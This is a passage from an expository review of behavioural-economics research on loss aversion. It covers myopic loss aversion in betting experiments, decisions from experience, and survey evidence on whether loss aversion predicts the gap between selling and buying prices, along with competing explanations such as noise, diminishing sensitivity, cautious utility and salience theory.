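Under textbook expected utility, students should bet everything in both conditions, because each unit staked earns an average profit of one-sixth of a unit and the sums are tiny compared with their wealth. Even someone with logarithmic utility would bet the whole sum if their total wealth were more than 15 times the amount provided for each round. Students bet far less, averaging 50% and 67% of the sum in the two conditions.

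Random errors can lower the average bet because nobody can bet more than everything, so every error is a bet that is too small. They can also produce a difference between the conditions, because people who make Fechner-type errors make more of them when the errors cost less, and betting too little in one round costs a third as much as betting too little in each of three. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna mention the Fechner model as a possible explanation for the individual bets.

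The logit model, a close relative of the Fechner formula, gives an estimate of this difference. Suppose people have linear utility, can bet any fraction of their money, and have the same amount of noise in both conditions. If noise brings the average bet down to 67% with three-round decisions, the model predicts 56% with single rounds. That accounts for 11 of the 17 points that Gneezy and Potters found. With about 40 students in each group, the remaining 6 points could easily be chance.

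This explanation fits the replication with smaller returns less well. When the possible returns are 25% and −10%, the average profit on each unit is a tenth as large, so mistakes cost very little in either condition. The same amount of noise predicts a gap of about 1 percentage point, but the third row of the replication corresponds to a gap of roughly 8 points, assuming bets varied about as much as in the last row.

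A defender of expected utility could reply that noise grows with the spread of the possible payoffs. If noise is proportional to their standard deviation, the model predicts a gap of about 7 points at either scale of returns, again with an average bet of 67% for three-round decisions. That fits the results for the smaller returns but is well below the 17-point gap for the larger ones. The assumption was also chosen after the results were known, and if noise were instead proportional to the full range of payoffs, the model would predict no gap.

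### Risk aversion without a kink

Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues showed that ordinary curved utility can also produce the effect if it applies only to the money in the current decision. They used utility with constant relative risk aversion ρ, which makes a person bet a fixed fraction of the money available. With frequent results, the person looks at one round's money, and the best fraction is

(1 − i)/(1 + 2.5i), where i = 0.8^(1/ρ)

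With ρ = 0.15, the best bet is about 50% of the round's money. When the same person decides for three rounds at once, they have three rounds' money to absorb the losses, and all three bets lose only 30% of the time, so the best bet rises to about 89% in each round. Curved utility can therefore produce the effect without loss aversion, and if people choose without errors, it predicts a larger effect than Gneezy and Potters found.

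In 2015 the three economists presented this as the most standard version of expected utility. Their 2019 paper, *Is it myopia or loss aversion?*, stated that the model also requires narrow bracketing, meaning that people make each decision in isolation and ignore the rest of their money. This is a large concession, because a ρ of 0.15 would have made the students bet everything in both conditions if they had counted even a modest bank account as part of their wealth. In this model, as in the reply to Rabin that defines utility over income, total wealth no longer matters.

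Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues compared models using the combined bets of 249 people from Gneezy and Potters' experiment, Haigh and List's two groups and an experiment of their own, assuming logit errors throughout. Linear value with loss aversion gave a λ of 1.27 but fitted the bets less well than curved utility over the experimental money. A curved value function with gains and losses counted from the endowment fitted best, with an estimated λ of 1. This result favours a reference point without extra weight on losses.

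The researchers did not allow λ to fall below 1, so an estimate of exactly 1 may mean that the best value was lower. Their model also has no separate parameter for the size of the noise, so the estimates of the curve and λ reflect how erratic people are as well as what they like. This may be why the linear model gave nearly the same λ in all four groups, from 1.269 to 1.285. When λ is just above the threshold of 1.25, people who judge single rounds are almost indifferent to how much they bet, and the linear model can fit widely scattered bets only if people are nearly indifferent.

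### Deciding less often or seeing results less often

In Gneezy and Potters' experiment, the students who saw results less often also made fewer decisions. Later experiments that varied the two separately had conflicting findings. Senn (2015), in *Myopic loss aversion, the endowment effect for risk*, lists one study in which less frequent results were enough to produce the effect, another in which the effect came from less frequent decisions, and a third in which both mattered about equally.

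Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2025), in *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion*, revisited the question in two much larger studies. They found that people took less risk mainly because they could change their investments often. How often they saw results mattered much less. This challenges the usual explanation, that investors suffer each time they look at their portfolios, and the advice to look less often.

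A version of myopic loss aversion could still hold if people add up gains and losses over the period each decision covers, even when they see the results one by one. But random error and narrowly bracketed risk aversion lead to the same prediction. Under both explanations, a three-round decision differs from a one-round decision because more money depends on it, and the timing of the results doesn't affect the best bet.

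Senn combined risks without changing how many decisions people made. Participants priced an even chance of winning 8 Swiss francs either before or after learning the result of another, unavoidable lottery. Myopic loss aversion, including the version that follows from Kőszegi and Rabin's model, predicts a higher price beforehand, when people can still think of the two lotteries together. Senn found weak evidence of this when participants could only win money in the unavoidable lottery. When they could only lose money in it, they offered more afterwards, even though a larger participation fee made the final amounts the same as in the win-only case.

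## Learning the payoffs by repeated choice

Gneezy and Potters told their students the odds, but investors mostly have to learn from results how often shares fall. Psychologists study this kind of learning by having a person choose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons on a screen, usually a hundred times or more. The person sees what each press paid but isn't told what the buttons can pay or how often. Psychologists call these choices decisions from experience, and they call choices between lotteries with stated odds decisions from description.

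People who read the odds can refuse a bet before losing anything, but people choosing between the buttons can only learn about losses by incurring some. In the review *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, Erev notes that people who read a description are too sensitive to rare outcomes at first, while most people who get feedback behave as if "it won't happen to me".

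### The same money in large and small numbers

In an experiment published in 2003, Greg Barron and Ido Erev turned the share-and-bond task of Thaler, Tversky and colleagues into a choice between two buttons. The safe button paid about 25 points on average and never lost points. The risky one paid 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 354, so it lost points on about 39% of presses. Over 200 presses, people chose the risky button 30% of the time. When Barron and Erev added 1,200 points to every payoff, which in practice ruled out losses, the rate rose to 51%, a pattern that looks like loss aversion.

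Erev, Ert and Yechiam (2008), in *Loss Aversion, Diminishing Sensitivity, and the Effect of Experience on Repeated Decisions*, repeated the task with 100 students and 100 presses per problem. Half of the students saw the original numbers. The other half saw the numbers divided by 100, with each point worth 100 times as much, so the money was the same. The table shows how often people pressed the risky button.

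| | Losses possible | Gains only |
|---|---|---|
| Barron and Erev, large numbers | 30% | 51% |
| Erev and colleagues, large numbers | 40% | 50% |
| Erev and colleagues, small numbers | 51% | 47% |

Within the 2008 experiment, the rate rose from 40% to 51%. The usual comparison, between 30% and 51%, uses figures from different experiments. A second pair of problems in the 2008 experiment gave a similar result. With large numbers, students took less risk when they could lose, and with small numbers they took slightly more. Expected utility predicts no difference between the two groups, because both played for the same money.

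Prospect theory with a constant λ doesn't predict the difference either. If gains and losses have the same exponent α, dividing every payoff by 100 divides the value of both buttons by 100^α, without changing which is better. With λ = 2.25 and no curvature, the risky button is worth about −21 and the safe one +26 in large numbers, and −0.21 and +0.26 in small ones, so a loss-averse person should avoid the risky button in both cases. Unequal exponents would make λ depend on the unit, but with the average exponents that Imai and colleagues found, the change of unit lowers the weight of a loss by only about a sixth.

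Random error of a fixed size could be part of the explanation, since it affects choices more when the values are closer together. But for people to press a button 40% of the time when it is worth 47 points less, the error would need a standard deviation of about 185 points. With that much error, people could not learn from payoffs of a few points, but they do. Yechiam and Hochman (2012), in *Losses as modulators of attention*, describe an experiment in which people won 2 points for guessing a colour correctly and lost 2 for a mistake. One colour was right on 70% of trials, and people chose it on 89%.

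### Diminishing sensitivity

Erev and colleagues attribute the results to diminishing sensitivity, the tendency for a given difference to matter less as the amounts grow. The safe investment button nearly always pays something, and if all gains feel similar, the much larger gains from the risky button don't make up for its losses. Replacing the amounts with their square roots and setting λ = 1 gives the safe button a value of 4.9 and the risky one 4.4, so a person can prefer the safe button without loss aversion.

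To separate the two explanations, they gave 45 students four problems of 100 presses each. The risky button always had two equally likely payoffs. The last two columns show how much better the safe button is according to each explanation. Their values can only be compared within the same column.

| Safe button | Risky button | Safe button chosen | Loss aversion (λ = 2.25, no curvature) | Square roots (λ = 1) |
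|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 or −1,000 | 51% | 625 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 or 0 | 70% | 0 | 9.3 |
| 400 | 1,400 or −600 | 76% | 375 | 13.5 |
| 1,400 | 2,400 or 400 | 66% | 0 | 2.9 |

Loss aversion should have had its greatest effect in the first problem, but students pressed the two buttons about equally often. The 11 students who started with that problem had won nothing yet and chose the risky button 66% of the time, so earlier winnings don't explain the result. Another 30 students had a safe button that won or lost 200 instead of always paying zero. They still chose the button that won or lost 1,000 on 57% of presses, which suggests that boredom with a constant zero isn't the reason either.

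A square-root curve has the same weakness as a constant λ, because dividing every payoff by 100 leaves the better button better. Erev and colleagues therefore let the curve depend on how much the payoffs jump about. In their model the exponent is

α = (1 + V)^(−0.15)

where V is the average change from one payoff to the next. For someone who keeps pressing the risky investment button, V is about 400 in large numbers and 4 in small ones, so the exponent is about 0.41 in the first case and 0.79 in the second. The formula has little independent support, since they chose it to fit these results along with 40 earlier conditions. But when they added λ to the model as a free parameter, the best value was exactly 1.

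Diminishing sensitivity also fails in a similar task with smaller numbers. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, had students choose between coloured doors. One door always paid 20 points, while another paid 0 or 40 with equal chances. Other doors took away the same amounts. When the students read descriptions of the gambles, they were cautious about gains and took risks with losses, as diminishing sensitivity predicts. When the same students learned the payoffs by opening doors, they did the reverse. A curve that flattens for larger amounts can't produce this second pattern, though the students played for points and course credit, not money.

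### Relying on a few past outcomes

The other part of the model is memory. Erev and colleagues assume that a person usually recalls a few past outcomes from each button and presses the button with the better average. Someone who does this will often overlook rare outcomes.

In another of Barron and Erev's problems, the safe button always paid 3, and the risky one paid 32 with a chance of 1 in 10 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.2. Suppose a person recalls five outcomes from the risky button. The chance that none of them is a 32 is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the button then looks worthless. If at least one is a 32, the recalled average is 6.4 or more, and the risky button looks better. The person therefore presses the safe button 59% of the time, although it pays less on average. In the fitted model, the number of recalled outcomes is equally likely to be any number from one to six, which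 raises the figure to 70%. The actual rate was 72% (Blavatskyy, 2003, *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*).

With the signs reversed, people chose a 1 in 10 chance of losing 32 over a sure loss of 3 on 60% of presses. Reliance on small samples predicts this preference too, because the large loss is usually missing from a small sample.

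Blavatskyy offers a still simpler rule, that people prefer whichever option more often gives the higher payoff. It correctly predicts the majority choice in all eight problems he examines, as well as the even split between 0 and a gamble on ±1,000. But it also predicts an even split between 1,000 and a gamble on 2,000 or nothing, where 70% of choices were for the safe 1,000, so people evidently take some account of payoff size.

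A model in which people rely on small samples of past outcomes also predicts how loss-averse people would choose, while allowing for erratic choice. In this model, a person facing the first problem in the table above recalls one to six outcomes from the risky button and presses it if their combined value is positive. With λ = 1 and ties broken by a coin toss, the person presses it half the time. With λ = 2.25, a win no longer makes up for a loss, and the rate falls to about 25%. The students' rate was 49%, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so under this model the data clearly exclude a typical λ of 2.25. A λ of 1.3 would give 40%, which is at the edge of what the data allow.

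### Equal weights or random pressing

People who pressed at random or had learned nothing would also produce a rate near 50%. The investment problem is hard to learn. After ten presses of the risky button, even someone with a perfect record of the results would have a 1 in 4 chance of thinking it was the worse button. People also had little reason to try, because pressing the wrong button all 100 times cost them about 34 US cents.

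This objection is strong for the small-number results. In all four small-number problems, the risky button paid more on average, yet students chose it only 45% to 51% of the time. Erev and colleagues call this risk neutrality, but a risk-neutral person who had learned the payoffs would have pressed the risky button nearly every time. So the 51% rate is weak evidence that people give gains and losses equal weight.

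The four problems with 45 students are better evidence. As a group, the students pressed evenly when the choice was between 0 and ±1,000, but they preferred the safe button in the other three problems, so they weren't pressing at random throughout. The differences between the problems also grew over the 100 presses, whereas slow learning would matter most at the start. Individual students didn't all press evenly in the first problem either. If each press had been a coin toss, the standard deviation of their rates would have been 5 percentage points, but it was 29. Some students clearly leaned towards risk and others away from it, though some of this may reflect early luck. When Ert and Erev also showed people what the other button would have paid, which limits the effect of early luck, they found the same pattern with smaller differences.

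Yechiam and Ert's 2007 experiment, which Yechiam and Hochman describe, separates the explanations best because random pressing, loss aversion and equal weighting each predict a different result. The experiment had three buttons, and one version subtracted 2 from every payoff, which made losses possible.

| Gains only | Chosen | Losses possible | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 6 | 36% | −2 or 4 | 52% |
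| 1 or 4 | 28% | −1 or 2 | 31% |
| 2 for certain | 36% | 0 for certain | 17% |

Random pressing would give each button a third of the choices. With λ = 2.25 and no curvature, the certain 0 is the best button on the right, but people chose it least. They preferred the button with the largest losses, which also had the highest average. In the version without losses, choices looked much more like random pressing.

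### Attention without extra weight

Yechiam and Hochman conclude from such results that losses cause brief arousal, which makes people pay more attention to the whole task, including the gains. In the Fechner formula, this means that a possible loss reduces the noise σ and leaves λ at 1.

In Yechiam and Hochman's clearest example, people chose between a button that gave about 35 points and one that gave 200 or 1 with equal chances. For a second group, the 1 became a loss of 1. This made the risky button slightly worse, so both loss aversion and expected utility with a constant σ predict that the second group will press it a little less. They pressed it more, on 66% of trials compared with 56% in the first group. By the Fechner formula, σ would have to fall from roughly 430 points to 160 to produce this change. The two groups had only 57 people in total. To explain results like this, Paul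 Slovic and colleagues have instead suggested that a small loss makes a large gain look better by contrast. Yechiam and Hochman reply that contrast can't explain why losses also help when a wrong answer brings only a loss.

Measurements of pupil size and heart rate support the first step of the account. In an experiment by Hochman and Yechiam, people chose between winning or losing 1 and winning or losing 2, and picked each option about equally often. Their pupils widened more and their hearts beat faster after losses than after equal gains, but those who reacted more strongly to losses were no more likely to avoid the larger ones. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2016), in *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains*, found that most people also search more when they might lose. Lejarraga and colleagues concluded that extra attention to losses seems necessary for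 loss aversion in choice but is not enough to produce it.

The attention account makes it harder to test expected utility. If possible losses change how noisy choices are, a difference in choice rates between problems with and without losses need not mean that people value the outcomes differently.

### Six conditions that favour loss aversion

Large numbers have a similar effect when people know the odds. In experiments with described gambles and no feedback, Ert and Erev identified six conditions that make people look loss averse. The table gives the share of people who favoured the riskier option, except in the last row, which gives the share of choices. The gambles have even chances in every row but the last. A shekel was worth about 27 US cents and contains 100 agorot.

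| Condition | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing means keeping the status quo | "Do you want to play" for ±1,000 agorot: 32% | Choose between 0 and ±1,000 agorot: 49% |
| The safe option makes a gain more likely | 500 agorot, or 1,500 or −500: 38% | 3,500 agorot added, so both options always pay: 54% |
| Large numbers | 500 agorot, or 1,500 or −500: 38% | The same amounts in shekels: 51% |
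| High stakes | 0, or ±100 shekels: 22% | 0, or ±10 shekels: 48% |
| Most other gambles on the list are better | ±2 shekels, or ±10: 34% | The same pair in the middle of the list: 62% |
| A long series where careful calculation gains little | 90 problems with similar averages: 41% | 90 problems, some with clearly different averages: 50% |

The wording mattered only when the numbers were large. When the first question was in shekels instead of agorot, 53% of people agreed to play, about the same as the 52% who chose the gamble over 0.

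In the long series, people started out neutral and became more cautious, although they never saw the outcome of a gamble. Ert and Erev suspect that participants began to use simple rules, such as avoiding the worst outcome, when doing so barely reduced their average payoff. This would be a problem for any experiment that estimates λ from dozens of gambles with nearly equal average payoffs.

The high-stakes result may not be about losses. Only 26% of the same people preferred an even chance of winning 200 shekels to a certain 100, so they were almost as cautious when they couldn't lose. In *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon dispute that loss aversion depends on the stakes, having found no such dependence even when the high stakes were 200 times the low ones. Their method separates loss aversion from the curvature of utility and from distorted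 probabilities. Their questions were more complex than Ert and Erev's, which may matter if people fall back on simple rules when a choice is hard.

### Sampling first and choosing once

People in the button experiments learn the odds differently from people in the usual experiments, and they also make many small choices and are paid for each one. In a variant called the sampling paradigm, they look at as many outcomes as they like without gaining or losing anything, then make one choice that counts. This makes their situation closer to that of someone who has read a description.

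Busch and Pachur, in *Is there a Description-Experience Gap in Loss Aversion?*, collected the six available datasets that included mixed gambles and compared this method with described gambles. Each dataset had only 10 to 34 mixed gambles. They fitted prospect theory to the choices and found a λ above 1 under both methods in most datasets. The difference between the methods was small (0.14 standard deviations) and not statistically credible. They called for larger studies with more mixed gambles.

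Busch and Pachur have since concluded more firmly, and unexpectedly, that people are more loss averse after sampling than after description. A later version of their meta-analysis, under the same title, indicated this difference with more than 430 people per method, about as many as in the first version. In *What Drives Loss Aversion Across Learning Contexts in Risky Choice?* (2026), they report that a large new experiment confirmed it. The experiment is stronger evidence than the meta-analysis because the earlier datasets had so few suitable gambles that the result may depend on how they are analysed.

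Learning from experience therefore doesn't remove loss aversion by itself. The evenly split choices in the button experiments may depend on small payoffs, on feedback after every press, or on the particular gambles. Loss aversion also depends on how people express their preferences. In *Loss Aversion in Choices Versus Valuations from Experience*, Seidler had people sample outcomes and then either value a single lottery or choose between two with the same average. People gave losses no extra weight when valuing lotteries, but when choosing, they preferred lotteries that offered only gains to those that could also bring losses.

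## Surveys that measure both effects in the same people

Seidler's result fits poorly with the standard explanation of the endowment effect, which uses the same λ for choices and for prices. If that explanation is right, people who are more loss averse about bets should have a larger gap between their selling and buying prices. Average prices can't show whether they do, so several teams have measured both effects in the same people.

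### What a shared cause predicts

Chapman and colleagues work out the gap for a ticket with an even chance of a prize. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, where people compare outcomes with what they expected, they give the ratio as

WTA/WTP = (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η)

In third-generation prospect theory, where people compare the two options state by state, it is

WTA/WTP = λ^(1/β)

where β is the curvature of value. Both ratios rise with λ, and both equal 1 when λ is 1.

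With a prize of $10, η = 1 and λ = 3, the first formula gives a ratio of 2. The seller asks $5, so the buyer should offer $2.50, but this formula treats the whole price as a loss even when the ticket wins. If the buyer first subtracts the price from the prize, as in Chapman and colleagues' starting equation, she offers $3.33 and the ratio is 1.5. In third-generation prospect theory, with the equivalent λ of 2 and β = 1, the seller asks $6.67 and the buyer offers $3.33. Under either theory, a gain-seeking person offers more to buy the ticket than she asks to sell it.

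Expected utility predicts almost no gap between anyone's buying and selling prices for the ticket. It also predicts that people who ask more as sellers will offer more as buyers, since a cautious person values the ticket less in both roles than a bolder person does.

### Four surveys of American adults

Chapman and colleagues tested these predictions in four paid surveys with 4,000 people, chosen to represent American adults. They surveyed 2,000 people in early 2015 and 1,465 of the same people about six months later, then a new sample of 1,000 in 2016 and another in 2020.

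Each participant priced two lottery tickets, as both a seller and a buyer. One ticket gave an even chance of about $10 or nothing. Sellers chose between keeping the ticket and selling it at a series of rising prices. Buyers received $10 and chose between keeping all of it and buying the ticket at a series of falling prices. Participants did one task early in the survey and the other late, in random order.

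On average, people asked 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and offered 68% to buy it, or about $4.50 and $3.40 for a ticket worth $5. The ratio of the averages is 1.32, almost the same as the 1.30 in Plott and Zeiler's original lottery rounds. 58% of people asked more than they offered, 12% named the same price for both, and 30% asked less.

The surveys measured loss aversion in three ways. In 2015 and 2020, the researchers estimated λ from ten choices picked by a computer. In 2020, people also stated the largest loss they would accept in a coin toss with a fixed gain, such as $5. In 2016 and 2020, they stated the sure gain or loss they considered as good as an even chance of winning or losing the same amount. The table shows how each measure correlated with the gap. A positive number means more loss-averse people tended to have a larger gap.

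| Measure of loss aversion | People | Correlation with WTA/WTP | Correlation with WTA − WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ from ten choices | 3,000 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Largest acceptable loss | 1,000 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Sure sum as good as a win-or-lose bet | 2,000 | −0.40 | −0.38 |

Only the two correlations in the bottom row differ clearly from zero, and their sign is opposite to the prediction. Controlling for ordinary risk aversion shrinks them to −0.21 and −0.12 and leaves the others unchanged. The data are compatible with a true correlation of at most about 0.08 for the λ from ten choices and about 0.2 for the largest acceptable loss.

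Chapman and colleagues repeated the analysis for many subgroups, such as people with high incomes or little education. Of 150 results, 26 were statistically significant at the 10% level, 6 of them positive and 20 negative. If there were no link and the tests were independent, chance would produce seven or eight of each.

### Why noise doesn't explain the missing link

Careless answers could hide a real link, because random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. This is why people priced two tickets in each role. If the errors in someone's two selling prices are unrelated, whatever the two prices have in common must come from the person and not from the errors. In simplified form, the correction is

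true correlation = observed correlation / √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ is the correlation between people's two selling prices and r₂ is the correlation between their two buying prices.

*Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reports the correlations for the first survey. The two selling prices had a correlation of 0.71 with each other, and the two buying prices 0.74. With that much noise, a true correlation of 0.5 between selling and buying prices would be observed as about 0.36. The observed correlation was −0.06 for each ticket, or −0.09 after correcting for noise.

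The researchers applied the same correction to the bottom two rows of the table above, since people had answered each of those questions twice. They couldn't apply it to the λ from ten choices, because they estimated it only once per survey. Estimates of λ for the same people six months apart had a correlation of about 0.4. Even if only 40% of the variation in λ reflects real differences between people, the upper limit on its correlation with the gap rises from 0.08 to only 0.12, or slightly more after allowing for noise in the gap.

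Some people in the 2016 survey clearly weren't paying attention. A warning appeared when someone chose an option that was plainly worse than the alternative, and in the buying and selling questions, about two-thirds of the people who saw it kept their answer. But excluding the fastest tenth of participants, or those who failed an attention check, did not reveal a positive link between the gap and loss aversion.

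### Selling and buying prices as separate traits

Across all 4,000 people, the corrected correlation between selling and buying prices was −0.11, so what someone would accept for a ticket barely predicts what they would pay for it. This is harder to reconcile with expected utility than the average gap between the two prices. If random errors differ from one answer to the next, expected utility predicts a corrected correlation close to 1. If everyone added 20% to their selling price out of habit, that would produce a gap, but people who asked a lot would still offer a lot.

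The reference-dependent theories don't predict this result either, at least in their usual form with linear utility. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, every seller should ask the expected value, so selling prices should differ between people only by noise, but each person's two selling prices were similar. Third-generation prospect theory predicts a strong negative correlation between selling and buying prices, because a higher λ raises the selling price and lowers the buying price. Differences in ordinary risk aversion would make the correlation more positive, but they would have to cancel the effect of λ almost exactly to produce this result.

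Selling prices and buying prices each correlated with other measures of risk aversion, but with different ones. The table shows corrected correlations from the 2016 survey. More risk-averse people should name lower prices, so the correlations should all be negative.

| Measure of risk aversion | Selling price | Buying price |
|---|---|---|
| Sure sum as good as a fixed gamble | −0.66 | 0.04 |
| The same, with a prize that depends on the colour of a ball | −0.66 | 0.07 |
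| Gamble as good as a fixed sum | −0.03 | −0.45 |
| Gamble as good as another, fixed gamble | 0.12 | −0.28 |

Chapman and colleagues explain this with the idea behind Sprenger's experiments, that people treat the fixed option on a list as something they already have. On this view, someone who states a sure sum for a fixed gamble is in effect selling the gamble, and someone who states a gamble for a fixed sum is buying one. The difference between the two kinds of answer correlated at 0.54 with the gap between selling and buying prices, although only the price questions mentioned buying or selling.

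Sprenger attributed the difference between the two tasks to loss aversion, but the surveys give a reason to doubt this. If loss aversion keeps buying prices down, they should correlate most strongly with a measure that involves losses. Yet buying prices correlated only −0.18 with loss aversion, measured by the largest acceptable loss. They correlated more strongly with the two measures at the bottom of the table, neither of which involves a loss. The comparison is imperfect because the −0.18 comes from the 2020 survey and the other correlations come from the 2016 survey.

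People may differ in how readily they leave the fixed option, which appeared on the left of every list. Someone reluctant to leave it asks a high price as a seller and offers a low one as a buyer. If this reluctance varies between people about as much as their attitude to risk does, it cancels the positive correlation that expected utility predicts. It would also explain why the risk measures fall into the two groups in the table. The correction for noise can't remove this effect, because the reluctance shifts both of a person's selling prices in the same way, and likewise both buying prices.

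This can't be the whole explanation. A person who tends to choose the fixed option should also refuse more bets when that option is a certain $0, which would create a link between the gap and the largest acceptable loss, but no such link appeared. The layout of the lists also can't have hidden a link between the gap and the λ from ten choices, because people made those choices one at a time.

### Studies that found a link

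Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann found a strong link between loss aversion and the endowment effect among the German car customers who accepted or rejected their coin tosses. The customers also priced a toy model of one of the manufacturer's cars, once as if they owned it and once as if they didn't. On average, they asked €5.50 to sell it and offered €3.24 to buy it. The ratio of selling to buying price averaged 1.05 among customers who accepted every coin toss and 2.18 among those who accepted losses of up to €4. Overall, the rank correlation between loss aversion and the ratio was 0.68.

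This correlation is surprisingly high. If both measures were about as reliable as the repeated prices in the American surveys, noise alone would keep the correlation below roughly 0.75, so a correlation this high would mean that the gap and loss aversion are almost the same thing. The correlation could also arise because some customers tend to turn down any deal. They would refuse to buy or sell at most prices and refuse most bets, even if they gave losses no extra weight. Twelve interviewers collected the answers face to face, and differences in how they explained the tasks could also have raised the correlation.

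The use of a toy car rather than a lottery ticket doesn't easily explain why the German and American results differ. People may dislike losing a toy car more or less than they dislike losing money, so λ for the car could differ from λ for a bet. A lottery ticket pays money, so a single λ should cover both tasks. The link between the endowment effect and loss aversion should therefore be stronger with lottery tickets, but the evidence suggests it is weaker. The customers' selling and buying prices had a correlation of about 0.56, probably because some people like toy cars more than others do, which raises both prices.

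Dean and Ortoleva (2015), in *Is it All Connected?*, a working version of a study published in 2019, found a link between loss aversion and the endowment effect for lottery tickets. In their study, 190 students at Brown University priced three tickets as both sellers and buyers, and judged bets that could win or lose money. The average gap between selling and buying prices was 14% of a ticket's expected value, and the average loss aversion coefficient, λ, was 1.29. After controls for risk aversion, gender and other traits, students whose loss aversion was one standard deviation higher had a gap 0.39 standard deviations larger on average.

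Most of this link seems to come from the buying prices. Students who were cautious about bets that could lose money were also cautious as buyers, with a correlation of 0.63. But the two tasks are nearly the same, because paying $4 for an even chance of $10 means winning $6 or losing $4. As sellers, these students tended to ask for slightly less, with a correlation of 0.26 between caution about bets with a possible loss and caution in selling prices. Third-generation prospect theory predicts that loss-averse sellers will ask for more, though ordinary risk aversion could outweigh the effect of λ.

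Chapman and colleagues think the students' ability is the most likely reason for the difference from their own results. Better students may see more easily that buying a ticket is a bet with a possible loss, which would make their answers to the two questions more consistent. In the 2020 survey, the correlation between the largest acceptable loss and the difference in prices was 0.21 among the 47 people who scored in roughly the top 5% on a short intelligence test. It was 0.15 among 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Both figures are in the direction this explanation predicts but well below 0.39, and neither group showed a link when λ from ten choices replaced the largest acceptable loss.

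Fehr and Kübler (2022), in *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, found no link between the endowment effect and loss aversion in a representative sample of German households. Interviewers gave about 2,800 people either a towel or a notebook with a pen, each worth about €5, and offered a swap at the end of the interview. Only 32% swapped, whereas about half would be expected to without an endowment effect. The correlation between swapping and loss aversion was 0.01. Knowing from the start that they could swap made no difference, either for people with higher loss aversion or for those with lower. This differs from the result of the experiment that Campos-Mercade and colleagues ran in Bonn.

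This is weaker evidence against a link than the American surveys. A single decision about whether to swap reveals little about a person's endowment effect, since they may keep a towel because they already own it or because they like towels. The loss-aversion questions were hypothetical, and each paired a €45 gain with a loss of between €5 and €55, so only one of the six bets was unfavourable. The median person accepted only the bets that could lose €5 or €15, which implies a λ of about 2.25. About 94% refused at least one bet that was fair or better, and Fehr and Kübler suggest that λ may have varied too little between people to show a link.

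Swapping was still related to other decisions. People who swapped were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to move house in the following year, and in one part of the sample they were 6 to 7 points more likely to own shares. Fehr and Kübler suggest that swapping, moving and owning shares all involve giving up something familiar. The pattern fits a general willingness to part with things better than it fits a dislike of losing money on bets.

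### Where half the people are gain-seeking

Too little variation in λ can't explain the American results, because by each of the three measures about half of the people were loss averse and about half were not. This is in line with *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, which used some of the same surveys. Chapman and colleagues also report there that an average of 33% of people were gain-seeking in 11 earlier studies with results for individuals. Among the adults most like students, those under 35 with a college education, the figure was 31%.

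Outside the survey, the gain-seekers were also more likely to gamble, kept a larger share of their assets in stocks and had fewer financial assets overall. The measure of λ therefore reflected real differences between people, which makes its failure to predict the price gap more informative.

If λ caused the gap, about half of the American adults should have asked less to sell a ticket than they offered to buy it. Only 30% did, and this share falls to as little as 15% under other ways of reading prices off the lists. Some of these people may have made mistakes, but those who did this for one ticket had a 65% chance of doing it for the other.

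### Theories that separate the two effects

In cautious utility, a model that Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Pietro Ortoleva published in 2024, both effects come from people's uncertainty about their own preferences. A person has several utility functions in mind and judges each option by whichever gives it the lowest value in money. Suppose she isn't sure whether an object is worth $2 or $5 to her. She asks at least $5 to sell it, for fear of giving away something valuable, and offers no more than $2 to buy it, for fear of overpaying.

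The same caution can make her refuse bets. If she can't decide whether a $9 or a $15 gain would make up for a $10 loss, she turns down a coin toss unless she could win $15, so she behaves as if λ were 1.5. But someone can be very unsure how to weigh gains against losses and fairly sure what a ticket is worth, or the reverse, so the price gap and loss aversion need not be correlated. In another version of the theory, people go by the highest value instead of the lowest, which would explain why some offer more than they ask.

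Salience theory, from Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, holds that people give too much weight to whatever stands out. Someone who has just received a ticket compares it with having nothing, so its good points stand out and she asks a high price. In this theory, loss aversion comes from a separate tendency to give losses too much weight, which can also widen the gap between selling and buying prices. For the endowment effect and loss aversion to be unrelated, people who overweight losses more would have to be less influenced by what stands out, by just enough to cancel the link. The theory is therefore compatible with the survey results but doesn't predict them.

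Chapman and colleagues also mention Weaver and Frederick's preferred explanation, reference prices. This theory doesn't cover refusing bets, so the lack of a link between the endowment effect and loss aversion doesn't count against it. It fits the near-zero correlation between selling and buying prices less well. Suppose a person's own valuation and the reference price are independent, and each is equally likely to be $3 or $5. Sellers ask for the higher of the two and buyers offer the lower, so a quarter of people ask and offer $3, a quarter ask and offer $5, and half ask $5 and offer $3. This gives a correlation of 0.33, compared with −0.11 in the surveys. The theory can produce a correlation of zero if the reference price is above nearly everyone's own valuation.

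*Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) keeps λ as the cause of the gap but lets it change with the size of the transaction. The paper shows that a fixed λ gives no reason for the gap to disappear in larger or more familiar transactions, whereas a λ that approaches 1 does. This could help explain why the gap shrinks in repeated markets. The model could explain the American surveys only if a person's λ for pricing a ticket were unrelated to their λ for judging a bet. The paper offers a proof and numerical examples but no data on individuals.

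## Fitting expected utility with errors and prospect theory to repeated choices

Researchers test whether a theory describes individuals by fitting it to a long series of choices by the same person and checking whether a rival theory fits better. The standard example is Orme and Hey's experiment, in which 80 people saw the same 100 pairs of lotteries on two occasions. The lotteries paid £0, £10, £20 or £30, and people could choose one or say that they didn't mind which they got. Nobody could lose money, so the experiment can show whether people distort probabilities but not whether they are loss averse. Later researchers applied the same methods to bets that could lose money.

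### How to fit a theory to one person's choices

A theory combined with an error model gives a probability for every choice. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the parameters that make the person's actual choices most probable.

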